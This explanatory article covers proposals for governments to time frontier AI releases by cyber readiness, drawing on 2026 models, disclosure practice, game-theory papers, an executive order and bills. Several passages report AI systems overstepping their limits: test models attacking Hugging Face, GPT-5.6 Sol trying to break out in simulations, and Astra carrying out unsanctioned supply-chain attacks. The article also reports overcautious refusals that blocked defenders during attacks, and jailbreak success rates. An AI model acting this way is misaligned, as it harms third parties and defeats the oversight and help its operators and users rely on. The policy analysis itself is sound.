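# Proposals for governments to time the release of frontier AI models by cyber readiness

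## Who decides when a model is released, and why hacking ability made this a question for governments

Proposals to time the release of frontier AI models by cyber readiness would let a government, rather than the developer, decide when the public may use a model. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. The proposals concern cyber-capable models, which can find flaws in software and write working attacks on them with little human help. Some would delay release for a fixed period of government testing or software repairs. Others would hold a model back until a regulator finds that key sectors can withstand it, or would forbid release without a licence. The bills and orders came in 2026, the year two leading developers restricted their own models because of what those models could do to other people's software.

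### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never allowed, such as crash, hand over data or run the outsider's commands. An exploit is the code or sequence of inputs that takes advantage of the flaw. Real attacks usually chain several small flaws together. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which describes the internet-infrastructure company's tests on its own code, gives a typical example. The attacker uses one memory bug to read and write the program's memory, uses that access to control which instructions the program runs next, and then takes control of the system.

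A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers do not know about, so they have had zero days to repair it. A repair, called a patch, protects people who run the software only once they install it. Because of that lag, people who find flaws customarily tell the maintainers privately and publish the details later, a practice called coordinated disclosure. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of May 22, the usual interval is 90 days from discovery, or around 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. Published details help users see why they should update, but they also help attackers target people who have not.

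For a long time, defenders' best protection was that attacks were expensive. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, admits in *The zero-days are numbered* that the industry never expected to get rid of all exploits. Because an attacker needs only one gap while the defender has to cover everything, companies like Mozilla tried to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. Exploits were expensive largely because few people were skilled enough to find the hard flaws. A model that can find those flaws for the price of computing time weakens that defence.

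### The steps of a release

Release happens in steps, each with its own date. A developer's staff first use the model internally. Chosen partners may get access next, and if they are vetted defenders who get the model before the public, this is called a staged release. General access follows, letting anyone who signs up use the model on the developer's servers, where the developer can still refuse requests, watch for suspicious accounts and switch the model off. Finally, the developer may publish the model's parameters, known as open weights, which anyone can download and run and nobody can recall.

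Using a model internally, before release, already carries risk. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company, and OpenAI did not learn of it until a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*). OpenAI now requires the behaviour of models of this class to be evaluated before its own staff may use them.

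Developers have normally set their own release dates. A company tests its model against a policy it wrote, decides that the results are acceptable and picks a date, usually taking its rivals into account.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that surpasses all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and sets out a programme for giving it to defenders first. Anthropic gave access to eleven named partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

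Anthropic's three examples are concrete, and the maintainers have patched all of them, though the company no doubt picked them to impress. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

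In May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. It said Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity, though Cloudflare's own post gives no total. Firefox is the best-documented case. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 that Mythos Preview had found, compared with 22 in Firefox 148 that an earlier Anthropic model had found. Mozilla judged that an elite human researcher could have found any of the 271, and the novelty was in finding so many at once.

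The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do, and objected that Anthropic withholds the details that would let anyone check. VulnCheck, a firm that tracks vulnerabilities, searched the public register of known flaws and found 40 entries that credit Anthropic's researchers, only one of them explicitly tied to Glasswing. Disclosure delays probably explain part of the low numbers, since a flaw found in April need not appear in public before July. Mozilla's evidence is harder to dismiss because, although Mozilla worked with Anthropic and is not a neutral judge, it shipped the repairs in a public release.

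Cloudflare's tests partly support both sides of the dispute over whether Mythos is better than its rivals. The company ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its code repositories and tested other frontier models with the same set-up. The other models found a fair number of the same bugs, but they tended to describe them thoughtfully without producing a working attack. Mythos Preview could combine minor bugs into one serious exploit, run it, examine the failure and try again. If Cloudflare is right, Schneier's argument is stronger for finding flaws than for exploiting them.

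He was right that few patches had arrived. By late May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and the maintainers had patched 75. Anthropic pointed out that most of the 90-day window remained and that some maintainers patch without an announcement. It also conceded that too few people were available to do the work. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. People are also needed to check the model's findings. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 open-source flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as that serious, so the model's severity ratings were often too high.

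Anthropic chose every term of this arrangement. It picked the partners, offered them up to $100 million in free usage and set the price for usage after that. It made a wider release conditional on better safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it would itself decide when those safeguards were good enough. In its announcement, Anthropic mentions discussions with US officials about the model but no approval from them. It also suggests that an independent body might be the right place for security work on this scale in the medium term. Anthropic went on adjusting the terms alone. On October 6 it opened three tiers of access to its most capable models, including the newer Claude Mythos 5.1, for security professionals who qualify.

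### GPT-6 Astra

In September, OpenAI instead prepared its new model, GPT-6 Astra, for general release but withheld some of its capabilities.

The decision rested on the company's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that ties safety precautions to levels of risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, announced that Astra was the first model to reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

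- it can find zero-days of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention;
- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

In one expert-led assessment, OpenAI's model Astra built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a web file. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections, then concluded that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In a set of tests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one attempt in twelve still worked.

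The advanced cyber functions went first to a small group of testers. According to Forlini, the group included the US government and companies that OpenAI declined to name from its trusted-access programme. More defenders were to get access through a tier called Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends as the starting point for most of them. Forlini also reported that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI therefore has a reason to be generous in deciding who counts as a trusted defender, because it wants those defenders as customers. But too much caution can also hurt defenders. Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model during the July attack because Anthropic's models refused to help.

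Astra's release raises the question of how far outsiders should rely on a developer's own tests. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best keeps to what its users and developers intend. Its evidence included a simulation in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI decided on the release using its own evidence, four weeks before the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its results on September 28. In AISI's simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through its software suppliers, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The two tests measured different things, so both results may hold.

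OpenAI also used its discretion in late September to hold back an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was not good enough at staying within what it was authorised to do. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the successor's launch on November 17, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. The report does not show that the debut influenced the date, but a company that sets its own timetable has such events to consider.

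### What the models can do now

AISI measures attacking ability partly with cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to complete a whole attack by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a 32-step intrusion into a company's network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*; it passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks, and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol finished the same range in 7 of 10 attempts. AISI's ranges are easier than well-guarded real networks because they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But AISI also found that models kept getting further as it let them process more text, up to its limit of 100 million tokens (units of text), so a low score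 may partly reflect a small token limit.

Results for the later models come mostly from OpenAI and Irregular, a firm that works with it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 hard challenges built on real systems, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that two November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter, cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both reach the Critical threshold. In an OpenAI test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra got its own code to run in 53.5% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5%, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Still, no model broke into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges in Irregular's evaluation remained unsolved.

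OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* markets the two models for professional and everyday work, and OpenAI did not build them as hacking tools. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks attacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. This makes release timing awkward, because a rule that delays a model with dangerous hacking ability will often delay an office assistant too.

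OpenAI also sells specialised models, which it releases more narrowly. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported on November 5 that GPT-6 Cyber would at first go to a small number of approved customers. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Cyber, followed on December 2 with early access for eligible customers, according to ETV Bharat's *సైబర్ భద్రతకు OpenAI కొత్త అస్త్రం* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 to the general public between those two dates, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* took this to mean that OpenAI was openly selling what it had just called too risky for the public. Infobae reported, however, that OpenAI had tightened the default limits so far that GPT-6.2 is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. Both accounts can be partly right, because the limits restrict the use of an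 ability that the model still has. The public's protection then depends on how well the limits hold. In early tests, the GPT-6.2 models resisted attempts to get round their rules less well than GPT-6 Astra had, and OpenAI adjusted the refusals before releasing the models.

### From the developer to a public authority

A mistake about when to release a model would mostly harm those who had no part in the decision, such as hospitals, banks and volunteer maintainers with a backlog of patches, which gives governments a reason to get involved. In 2026 the US government took steps towards doing so, with a June executive order that singles out models above a classified cyber-capability threshold and an export-control order on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

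These proposals would move the decision on when to release a model from the developer to a public authority. The developer could still build and test the model, propose safeguards, and keep the model off the market for as long as it liked, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But it could no longer decide by itself that a model at the Critical level was ready for the public, as OpenAI did in September.

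## The argument for making release wait for defenders

A rule about releasing a model can ask any of four questions, and each one needs different evidence.

- Is the model safe? Officials answer this by testing the model itself. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).
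- Who gets it first? Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer.
- How long must it wait? Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported a delay that Anthropic imposed on itself in November, and that Amodei might extend if he was not satisfied with its safety work by January. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes the six weeks as a delay to training, and adds that Anthropic separately postponed the general release of some models until it could detect misuse better.
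- Are the people at risk prepared? A rule of this kind is a readiness condition: release waits until a regulator certifies that named sectors, such as hospitals or banks, meet a defensive standard.

Only a readiness condition makes release depend on how prepared defenders are rather than on the model. If water utilities were running unpatched software, the condition would hold back even a model that had passed every safety test and completed a 90-day wait. Once the utilities had patched their systems, the same model could be released unchanged. A fixed wait is a guess about readiness, because it assumes that defenders will have used the time to prepare.

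### The five premises

The case for letting a government hold a model until defenders are ready runs as follows:

1. Attackers and defenders both gain from the same model.
2. A defender has to build, test and install a patch, while an attacker needs only one working exploit.
3. Giving defenders the model earlier therefore reduces harm.
4. A developer bears the cost of a delay but not the full cost of the attacks that a delay would prevent.
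5. A public authority can therefore set the delay better than the developer can.

A scare in October 2026 over PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, shows how the first two work in practice. The PHP Foundation had known about the underlying flaw since 2024 but could not work out how anyone would exploit it or how to fix it. Researchers from the security firm Calif began auditing the code with OpenAI's tools on July 30 and identified an exploitable vulnerability on August 11. The repair took two months because it required major changes to the PHP engine. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) also raises the possibility that nobody would ever have exploited the flaw without AI, in which case the model helped create the danger as well as remove it.

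OpenAI uses the term "Defender's Window" for the time in which defenders can use a capability before attackers have it. There was such a window in the PHP case, but it is harder to establish whether it reduced harm. The people working on the repair kept the flaws secret for two months, but Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit them on October 17, four days before the patches came out. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of them. By October 23 most attacks had failed, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*, and the security company Sophos had withdrawn its report of a successful breach. One researcher told TechRadar for *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) that this may be partly due to an older protection that randomises where code sits in memory. He also expected the exploits to improve, with most PHP servers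 still unpatched.

A Vanderbilt University security researcher, writing later in Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, claims that attackers broke into systems in four countries within days. He calls AI finding the flaws before attackers did "luck, not a system". The two months probably limited the damage, though nobody has a comparison case. But the defenders' advantage was secrecy about two flaws, which ordinary coordinated disclosure can provide. Exclusive use of a model is a different advantage, so the argument for holding models back needs separate evidence that exclusive use helps defenders.

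### A game between a developer, a defender and an attacker

Two 2026 papers model the argument mathematically. One of them, *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), treats release as a Stackelberg game, in which the AI developer commits to a decision and then a defender and an attacker respond, knowing what it is.

The developer moves first and announces a window, the number of weeks it will keep the new model from the attacker. The defender gets the model immediately, and the attacker gets it when the window closes, or immediately if the window is zero. The developer can instead withhold the model from both sides for all 48 weeks of the game.

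The defender and the attacker then each take one action a week, at the same time, on a set of one to three software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The patch then reaches only about 11% of machines a week, a rate that Landolt and colleagues derive from the software sector's average of 63 days to fix a known problem. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, and can then attack every week until the patch has spread. Once a patch ships, the attacker can also find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Shipping a tested patch always succeeds, but the chance that any other action succeeds depends on which generation of model the player has.

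The developer's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a penalty for each week of withholding. Landolt and colleagues solve the contest backwards from its last week for every possible window, then pick the window with the highest payoff.

Nobody has measured the weekly success rates, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 estimate them by playing five experts: a defensive specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat-intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert used the same benchmark results and developers' reports on their own models to estimate the rates for five models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview. For Mythos Preview, the average estimates were a 31% chance per week of finding a flaw, 26% of building an exploit, 31% of writing a patch and 37% of testing it.

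With these averages, the expected number of weeks for a step is one divided by its weekly success rate. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker has an exploit after about 7 weeks and the defender ships a patch after about 10. If the defender has Mythos Preview but the attacker still has the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker needs nearly 12 weeks and the defender usually ships first. (These estimates leave out the attacker's option of working back from a patch.) The defender is also faster when both sides have weaker models. With GPT-4o, for example, the defender ships after about 35 weeks and the attacker needs about 39. In this game, the attacker's lead appears only once models become good at writing exploits, so it is not a permanent feature of software.

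As the model shared by attacker and defender improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency in the game rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's losses hardly changed. But for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws in play, the developer's best choice was to give defenders exclusive access to the new model for 24 weeks, which brought attack frequency back down to 0.27.

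Landolt and colleagues then checked how far the result depended on the panel's estimates. For each of the four steps from one model to the next, they drew 150 random sets of success rates, using the spread between the five experts to measure uncertainty. Early release to defenders was the developer's best choice in 80% to 95% of draws, with the highest share for Mythos Preview.

That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because the five personas run on one language model and share its blind spots, so their disagreement captures only part of the uncertainty. Every draw also used the same rules, under which the attacker cannot get a better model until the developer releases one. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on the cost of delay and chose a value from the range where an intermediate window came out best in a trial run with made-up capabilities. For Mythos Preview, however,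 a window stayed best at every cost they examined.

The length of the window is even less certain. For Mythos Preview, the game gives a median of 12 weeks with one flaw in play and 24 weeks with two. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that their model identifies a strategy, not a precise duration. That is reasonable for a paper, but it is little help to a legislator who has to write a number into a bill.

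### When attackers have other sources

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, drops the assumption that the developer controls what attackers can get. Some attackers can steal a model, train a copy on its outputs, buy access through intermediaries or use a comparable model from someone else. Commey therefore separates three classes of actor. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, can pursue these alternatives. Opportunistic adversaries mostly cannot, and their numbers grow as access gets easier. Defenders, the third class, are scattered, and many are small organisations and volunteer maintainers who are not on any developer's list of partners.

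The welfare that a release policy produces is:

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b(t) is the policy's benefit at time t, and H(t) is the expected harm. The factor e^(−ρt) gives later years less weight, with ρ as the discount rate. The last term, I, is a one-off loss from irreversible actions, such as publishing weights. Expected harm has two parts. One rises at an increasing rate as sophisticated adversaries pull ahead of defenders, and the other comes from opportunistic misuse.

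Commey uses the formula to compare four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window that ends in open weights with safeguards, immediate open weights with safeguards, and immediate open weights with few restrictions. "Release" in this paper means publishing the weights. That is a bigger step than letting the public use a model on the developer's servers, so the results do not apply directly to a model like GPT-6 Astra.

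Withholding hurts excluded defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, in terms of access, when the adversaries find substitutes faster. Write λ for the rate at which a group finds one, so that its average wait is 1/λ years. In Commey's baseline, adversaries wait about 1.05 years and defenders about 1.43, which gives the adversaries four or five months with the capability while many defenders go without. Publishing the weights would add q × e^(−λt) to what a group can be expected to have at time t, where q is how useful the model is to that group. Defenders gain more from publication than sophisticated adversaries do when:

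q(defenders) / q(adversaries) > e^(−(λ(adversaries) − λ(defenders)) × t)

If a model is equally useful to adversaries and defenders, the group that finds substitutes faster always gains less from publication, because it would probably have had a substitute anyway. In the extreme case, a state already holds an equivalent model, so withholding takes nothing from that state and can still deprive defenders of a tool. The result can reverse if the model is more useful to the faster group. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them, and after a year publication has still helped them slightly more than defenders.

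Even so, misuse by opportunistic attackers can outweigh everything that defenders gain from publication. These attackers have few other ways to get the capability, so publication gives them almost all of it.

At least one company has already been excluded while defending itself. OpenCode, which makes a coding tool, came under attack for 48 hours in mid-October and used frontier models to defend itself until their safety filters blocked further help. The company had applied to OpenAI's programme for defenders before the attack and, by coincidence, was accepted during it, according to Mint's *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity*. That is an opinion piece arguing for emergency access to unfiltered models, but OpenCode's reliance on lucky timing clearly shows a gap in the programme's coverage.

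Commey also works out the odds that a window gives defenders a real head start. The selected defenders have to deploy their protection before sophisticated adversaries find a substitute and before the window closes. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the probability is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is now the adversaries' rate. With the baseline values, in which defenders take about five months on average to deploy, a 90-day window works about 42% of the time and a one-year window about 70%. No window, however long, does better than 72%. Commey's bleaker example has defenders who need two years and adversaries who need three months. A one-year window then succeeds 11% of the time, and extending it forever adds almost nothing. The length of a hold therefore says little about protection unless someone also knows how fast both sides move.

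The defender-first window was the best policy in 31.3% of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, behind immediate open weights with safeguards at 43.6%. Controlled access was best in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These figures are shares of a chosen set of assumptions, not probabilities, and they change considerably with the set. For example, controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases when Commey narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when they were wide.

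The 31% can't be compared directly with the 80–95% in *The Oracle's Gambit* because the two papers compare different policies. Still, much of the difference arises because Commey also accounts for public benefits that a delay postpones and for attackers who have other sources. The third premise, that a head start reduces harm, holds in both models, but in Commey's it depends on defenders deploying quickly and attackers lacking substitutes.

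### From a head start to a government date

Neither paper models a regulator. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, the developer counts the defender's losses in full as its own, so the conflict of interest in the fourth premise never arises. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a real developer, weighing its private costs, may choose a shorter window than society would want, but they leave the remedy to future work.

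Commey does represent the conflict. A private developer maximises its profit minus the share of the harm it must bear, so it releases too early when that share is small and early release is profitable. Amodei's remarks fit this. He called six weeks a significant delay given the competition between American AI companies, and said voluntary commitments were not enough and the whole industry needed legally enforceable standards. This conflict is the best argument for a public authority, because the argument holds even if officials are no cleverer than developers. A rule that binds every competitor removes much of the penalty for waiting, even if the date it sets is only roughly right.

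But the conflict can also push a developer towards withholding a model for too long. Controlled access protects subscription revenue, usage data and customers' dependence on the provider, whether or not it gives anyone a head start. Commey points out that a developer who gains these advantages and ignores what excluded defenders lose may restrict a model more than society would want. OpenAI has such an interest because it sells defensive security to the defenders it selects. Before intervening, a regulator would have to work out whether the developer is withholding the model for too long or not long enough.

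The planner in Commey's model knows every input. A real authority would have to find out how long each kind of attacker needs to obtain a substitute, how long defenders take to install protection once they have access, and how many people would become attackers only if public access were easy. Commey lists six such quantities and reports that none has been measured.

A government might still be better placed than a developer to measure some of them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has warned organisations more than 4,300 times since late 2022 that someone was hacking them, according to Mint, and it scans the systems of nearly 7,800 critical-infrastructure organisations for vulnerabilities. No AI company is likely to know as much about who has patched what. The fifth premise could therefore be true, but it needs its own evidence, because an authority could pick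 a bad date even if the first four hold. If it ordered a 90-day hold when hospitals needed a year to install the patches and the most dangerous attackers already had a substitute, the public would wait three months for the model and get very little protection. Commey would end a window when milestones such as tested patches are met, rather than on a fixed date.

### Differential access

Defenders can also get a head start without the government setting a release date. Policy researchers proposed differential access in June 2025, which gives defenders more of a model's cyber capability than attackers can get and leaves the decisions to the developer. The developer first rates the model's skill at cyber tasks, from none to that of a well-resourced state. It then rates potential users by how securely they could handle the model and how much others depend on them.

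Three approaches follow from these ratings. For low-risk capabilities, the developer promotes access, for instance with open weights or discounts for security work. For mid-range capabilities, it manages access in tiers. An operating system maker might get nearly full access, a vetted researcher might get help with demonstration exploits, and the general public would get a version that refuses such requests. For the most dangerous capabilities, it denies access by default. Defenders can still benefit, because whoever runs the model can use it to test the defenders' systems and report the flaws without giving defenders access to the model.

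Under this scheme, developers could also agree among themselves to give major software makers 90 days to search their own code with a new model. Access could then widen in tiers as defenders repair the flaws, so no official would have to declare a whole sector ready on a particular day. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, with its chosen partners, is close to this kind of managed access. The government would support the process by paying for defensive work, helping infrastructure operators adopt the tools, and shielding developers from liability when they give vetted researchers wider access.

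The scheme fits Landolt and colleagues' result, because in their game the benefit comes from the order in which the two sides get the model. It does less for the excluded defenders Commey describes. Water utilities, schools and clinics are often attacked and have little money or expertise, and they would rank low on any test of how securely they could handle a powerful model. The 2025 proposal would reach them through security companies and software suppliers, but this helps only those with a participating supplier.

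Differential access also doesn't change developers' incentives. Vetting is slow and customers dislike having their work monitored, so a developer can win business from a stricter rival by vetting and monitoring them less.

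## Fixed waiting periods before release

The simplest rule a government can write requires every developer with a cyber-capable model to wait a fixed number of days before releasing it. How much this protects the public depends on who has the model during the wait and what they do with it.

In a review window, a government body has the model and may test it. A patch window is a fixed period for repairing the flaws the model has found, so software maintainers need the model or at least its findings. Repair usually takes longer than testing. Testers work on one model and can run many tests at once, while each repair requires a reviewer to confirm the flaw, a maintainer to write the patch and the owner of every affected machine to install it. None of these people works for the testers, and there may be millions of affected machines.

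The PHP flaw shows how much longer it can take to repair a flaw than to find it. The researchers found it in 12 days, but the patches came out ten weeks later, on October 21. A 30-day window starting when the audit began would have allowed enough time to find the flaw, but would have closed more than seven weeks before anyone could install the patches. A 90-day window would have closed on October 28, a week after the patches came out. The PHP flaw was unusually hard to repair, but a single fixed waiting period has to cover hard repairs too.

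### The executive order of June 2, 2026

President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* created a voluntary review for developers. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to produce a test and a framework for using it.

The test is a classified benchmarking process that measures the cyber capabilities of AI models. After consulting CISA, White House advisers and others, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to do well or badly on them. But it also prevents developers from looking up whether their models are covered, and outsiders from checking whether the NSA treats different companies' models alike.

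Under the framework, which the agencies completed in August but have not published, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access in order to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

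The order's review period of up to 30 days counts back from a model's release to trusted partners, which comes before its public release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's commentary, instead describes testing up to 30 days before planned release. Had the order applied to Claude Mythos Preview, the government would have had the model for up to 30 days before Amazon and Apple did. The order sets no minimum time between the partners' access and the public's, although most of the patching would happen then.

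A different part of the order covers repair. The Treasury, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators, again on a voluntary basis. The clearinghouse is meant to find and confirm flaws, decide which to repair first, coordinate the distribution of patches and keep organisations from duplicating scans of the same software. CISA also had to help agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

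This is a sensible list of the jobs that hold up repairs, but the order doesn't tie it to a release date. The order would let the clearinghouse have a new model on the first day of government access, so that maintainers could start repairs a month before the partners got access. But it would also let the NSA keep the model to itself for testing, and repairs would then start a month later. The NSA has mixed motives, because it breaks into foreign systems to gather intelligence and can use a flaw only until it is repaired.

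The order's section on frontier models ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models. This does not rule out the government blocking a release, because the disclaimer covers only that section and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' existing legal powers. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes the month as an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight, including both the voluntary review and export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to a model.

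The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If a developer joined the review and the agencies were still testing on day 45, the developer could not sue under the order to hold them to 30 days. It could release the model anyway, though this might damage its relations with the government.

The White House's 30-day period falls between the 90 days that its abandoned May draft would reportedly have allowed at most and the 14 days that industry requested. Two weeks might be enough for a set of prepared tests. Ninety days is the usual interval in coordinated disclosure, so it is a more natural length for repairs. Thirty days is a compromise, but it is much closer to the time testers need than to the time maintainers need.

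### The American AI Security Act

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey congressman, is the senior Democrat on the House intelligence subcommittee that deals with the NSA. On the day of the order, he called it a step in the right direction but objected that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Gottheimer 2026, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*). He announced his own bill, the American AI Security Act, on September 18 and introduced it on November 10 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican.

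The fullest account of the bill is from MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would coordinate with the Defense Department and the NSA to write regulations for the most powerful models. Before releasing such a model, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

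The review would last 30 days. The government could extend it once, by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. After that, deployment would generally depend on whether the developer had carried out the NSA's recommendations. If the government failed to finish the review in time, the developer could deploy the model anyway.

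The bill would also require a review when a developer deploys a substantially modified model, which could matter more than the length of the window. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, about eleven weeks later. If the second model counts as a substantial modification of the first, a full 60-day review would take up most of the time between them. Developers would then have a reason to save up improvements for fewer, larger releases, or to argue that each change was too small to count. The effect would depend largely on how the Commerce Department defined "substantial".

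Gottheimer argues that a government review is needed because outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace one. The argument about clearances is good, because a tester who doesn't know what foreign hackers can already do will struggle to judge how much a model adds. Whether the government has the capacity is a separate question. He treats repair mainly as a budget matter. In the same speech on November 17, he asked Congress to ensure CISA has the staff and money to help defend hospitals, water systems and local governments. Senate appropriators had proposed about $2.68 billion for the agency, about $77 million more than the year before.

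Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had proposed a milder rule in July. His *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would require a developer to give an NSA centre access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The NSA would then share guidance, which the developer could ignore. King & Spalding call this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime".

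Warner's bill, however, would let infrastructure operators and the companies that make their software use a secure NSA test-bed during the waiting period to find out what a new model would do to their systems. A water utility's supplier could in principle learn about a flaw on the first day and start repairing it. Three weeks is very little time to finish the repair, but the bill links testing to repair more clearly than either of the other two texts.

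Neither bill is likely to pass in its present form before this Congress ends in January, after which both would have to be reintroduced. The elections on November 3 gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lau and colleagues found the party eager to act on AI but not yet clear about how. Gottheimer has named national security and critical infrastructure as areas where the next Congress could legislate early.

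### What happens when the deadline passes

Any rule with a deadline needs a default that determines whether the model can be released or stays on hold if the regulator hasn't decided by then.

Under Gottheimer and Lawler's proposal, the developer may release the model if the agency misses its deadline. The agency would then lose its say over the model, so it has a strong reason to hire enough testers and examine the most dangerous capabilities first. The developer can also plan around a latest date. But the agency has easier ways to avoid missing the deadline. It can routinely extend every review, or issue a broad recommendation on day 59, such as "strengthen the safeguards against misuse", and work out the details later. Deployment generally depends on carrying out the recommendations, so the 60-day limit applies to the review but not to the total delay. A safeguard that takes four months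 to build would hold the model back for four months.

The developer gains if the government runs out of time. It can hand over its documents late, answer questions slowly or submit several models at once. To prevent this, the waiting period could start only when the file is complete, but officials could then delay its start by asking for more documents.

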